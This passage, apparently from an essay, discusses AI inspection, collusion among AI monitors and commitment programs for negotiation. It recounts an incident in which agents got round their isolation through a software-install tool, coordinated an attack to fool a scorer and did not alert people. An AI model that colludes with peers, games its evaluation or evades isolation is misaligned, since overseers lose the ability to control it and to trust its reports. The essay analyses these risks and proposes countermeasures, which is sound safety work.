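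The developer in this example need not intend any deception. Inspectors could reduce the problem by choosing some tests at random after the owner has handed over the final weights, and by asking for records of earlier failures. An owner determined to cheat would hide those failures but could not practise against the exact tests.

The agents' written reasoning was still useful in the Hugging Face case. METR learned a great deal from it about what they were trying to do. The agents did not seem interested in falsifying it, apparently because they thought the scorer would not read it. Agents that expected an inspector to read their reasoning might be less open.

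### AI systems that cooperate against their owners

Inspection can also lead AI systems to cooperate in ways their owners don't want, which is why Duclaux and colleagues worry about systems that monitor each other. If each system is tempted to report the other, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means colluding. Letting them inspect each other could then help them stay silent.

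The Hugging Face incident shows how readily agents can cooperate. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided up the work, and some gave up the chance to complete their own task to run experiments that could help only the others. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its task but concluded, "peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried.

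METR describes the agents exchanging messages and files, not examining each other's weights or programs to decide whom to trust, so the incident does not show that inspection leads agents to cooperate. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single research model, and they had similar tasks and a common interest in fooling the scorer. One researcher noted that their training had included some collaboration with other agents, which might also explain their behaviour.

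Towards the end, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. A signature helps identify the sender but doesn't show how the sender makes decisions. At least 19 agents published keys, and one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

METR also doesn't mention any reward for reporting other agents, so the case is weak evidence about AI systems that have a strong reason to report each other. It is still a warning to anyone planning to have one AI inspect another, because these agents cooperated with much less information than a full inspection would give them.

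Owners could use inspectors built by different developers, reward accurate reports and limit what the inspectors can send each other. They could also plant fake violations to see whether the inspectors report them, but this works only if the inspectors cannot tell fake violations from real ones. Limiting communication needs particular care because OpenAI's agents got around their isolation through an ordinary tool for installing software.

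Other countries may have reason to worry even if the AI systems serve their owners faithfully, because believable commitments make agreements easier whether or not they are good for anyone else. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide much of eastern Europe, with Finland on the Soviet side. Stalin demanded Finnish islands less than two months later. Hitler broke with Stalin in 1941, but two governments that could make binding promises might have kept to such a partition.

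### Sending a small program to negotiate

Many of these dangers come from showing a rival the whole system. Some people in online discussions suggest that each side should instead write a small program just for the negotiation. An isolated computer would run the two programs together and reveal only the agreement they reached. Each side's main AI systems would stay secret, and people could use the method too.

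This would make the second and third premises much easier to satisfy. A short program can be written for others to read, and its owner has a reason to make it clear, because rivals will hesitate to make concessions to a program they cannot understand. It also needs to contain far fewer secrets. It might still have to include the worst deal its owner would accept, so both sides would need to trust the computer that runs it.

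The proposal's main weakness is that nothing makes the programs' owners obey the result. B could submit an honest negotiating program while planning to break any agreement it reached, much as a ruler can send an ambassador who sincerely believes in a treaty the ruler intends to break. A could read every line of the program and find no trace of the plan. Supporters reply that no method of negotiating is any use if the parties won't respect the outcome. That is true, but inspection was supposed to show whether an enemy would respect an agreement.

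Negotiating programs are therefore most useful when the agreement does not depend on the owners' later choices. For example, they could divide money already in escrow or computing power at a jointly guarded site. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a weaker kind of commitment, in which others need only be able to detect a breach afterwards. Such promises suit parties with future dealings or a deposit at stake, but not a party that a single betrayal could destroy.

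Owners who negotiate by sending small programs can still make incompatible demands. If both programs insist on 60 percent of the resource, the negotiation fails. Requiring the owners to submit sealed programs at the same time would stop either from gaining by going first, but their demands could still clash. They could agree on a less damaging fallback, such as leaving the resource unused for a month and trying again, as long as this didn't encourage them to demand more.
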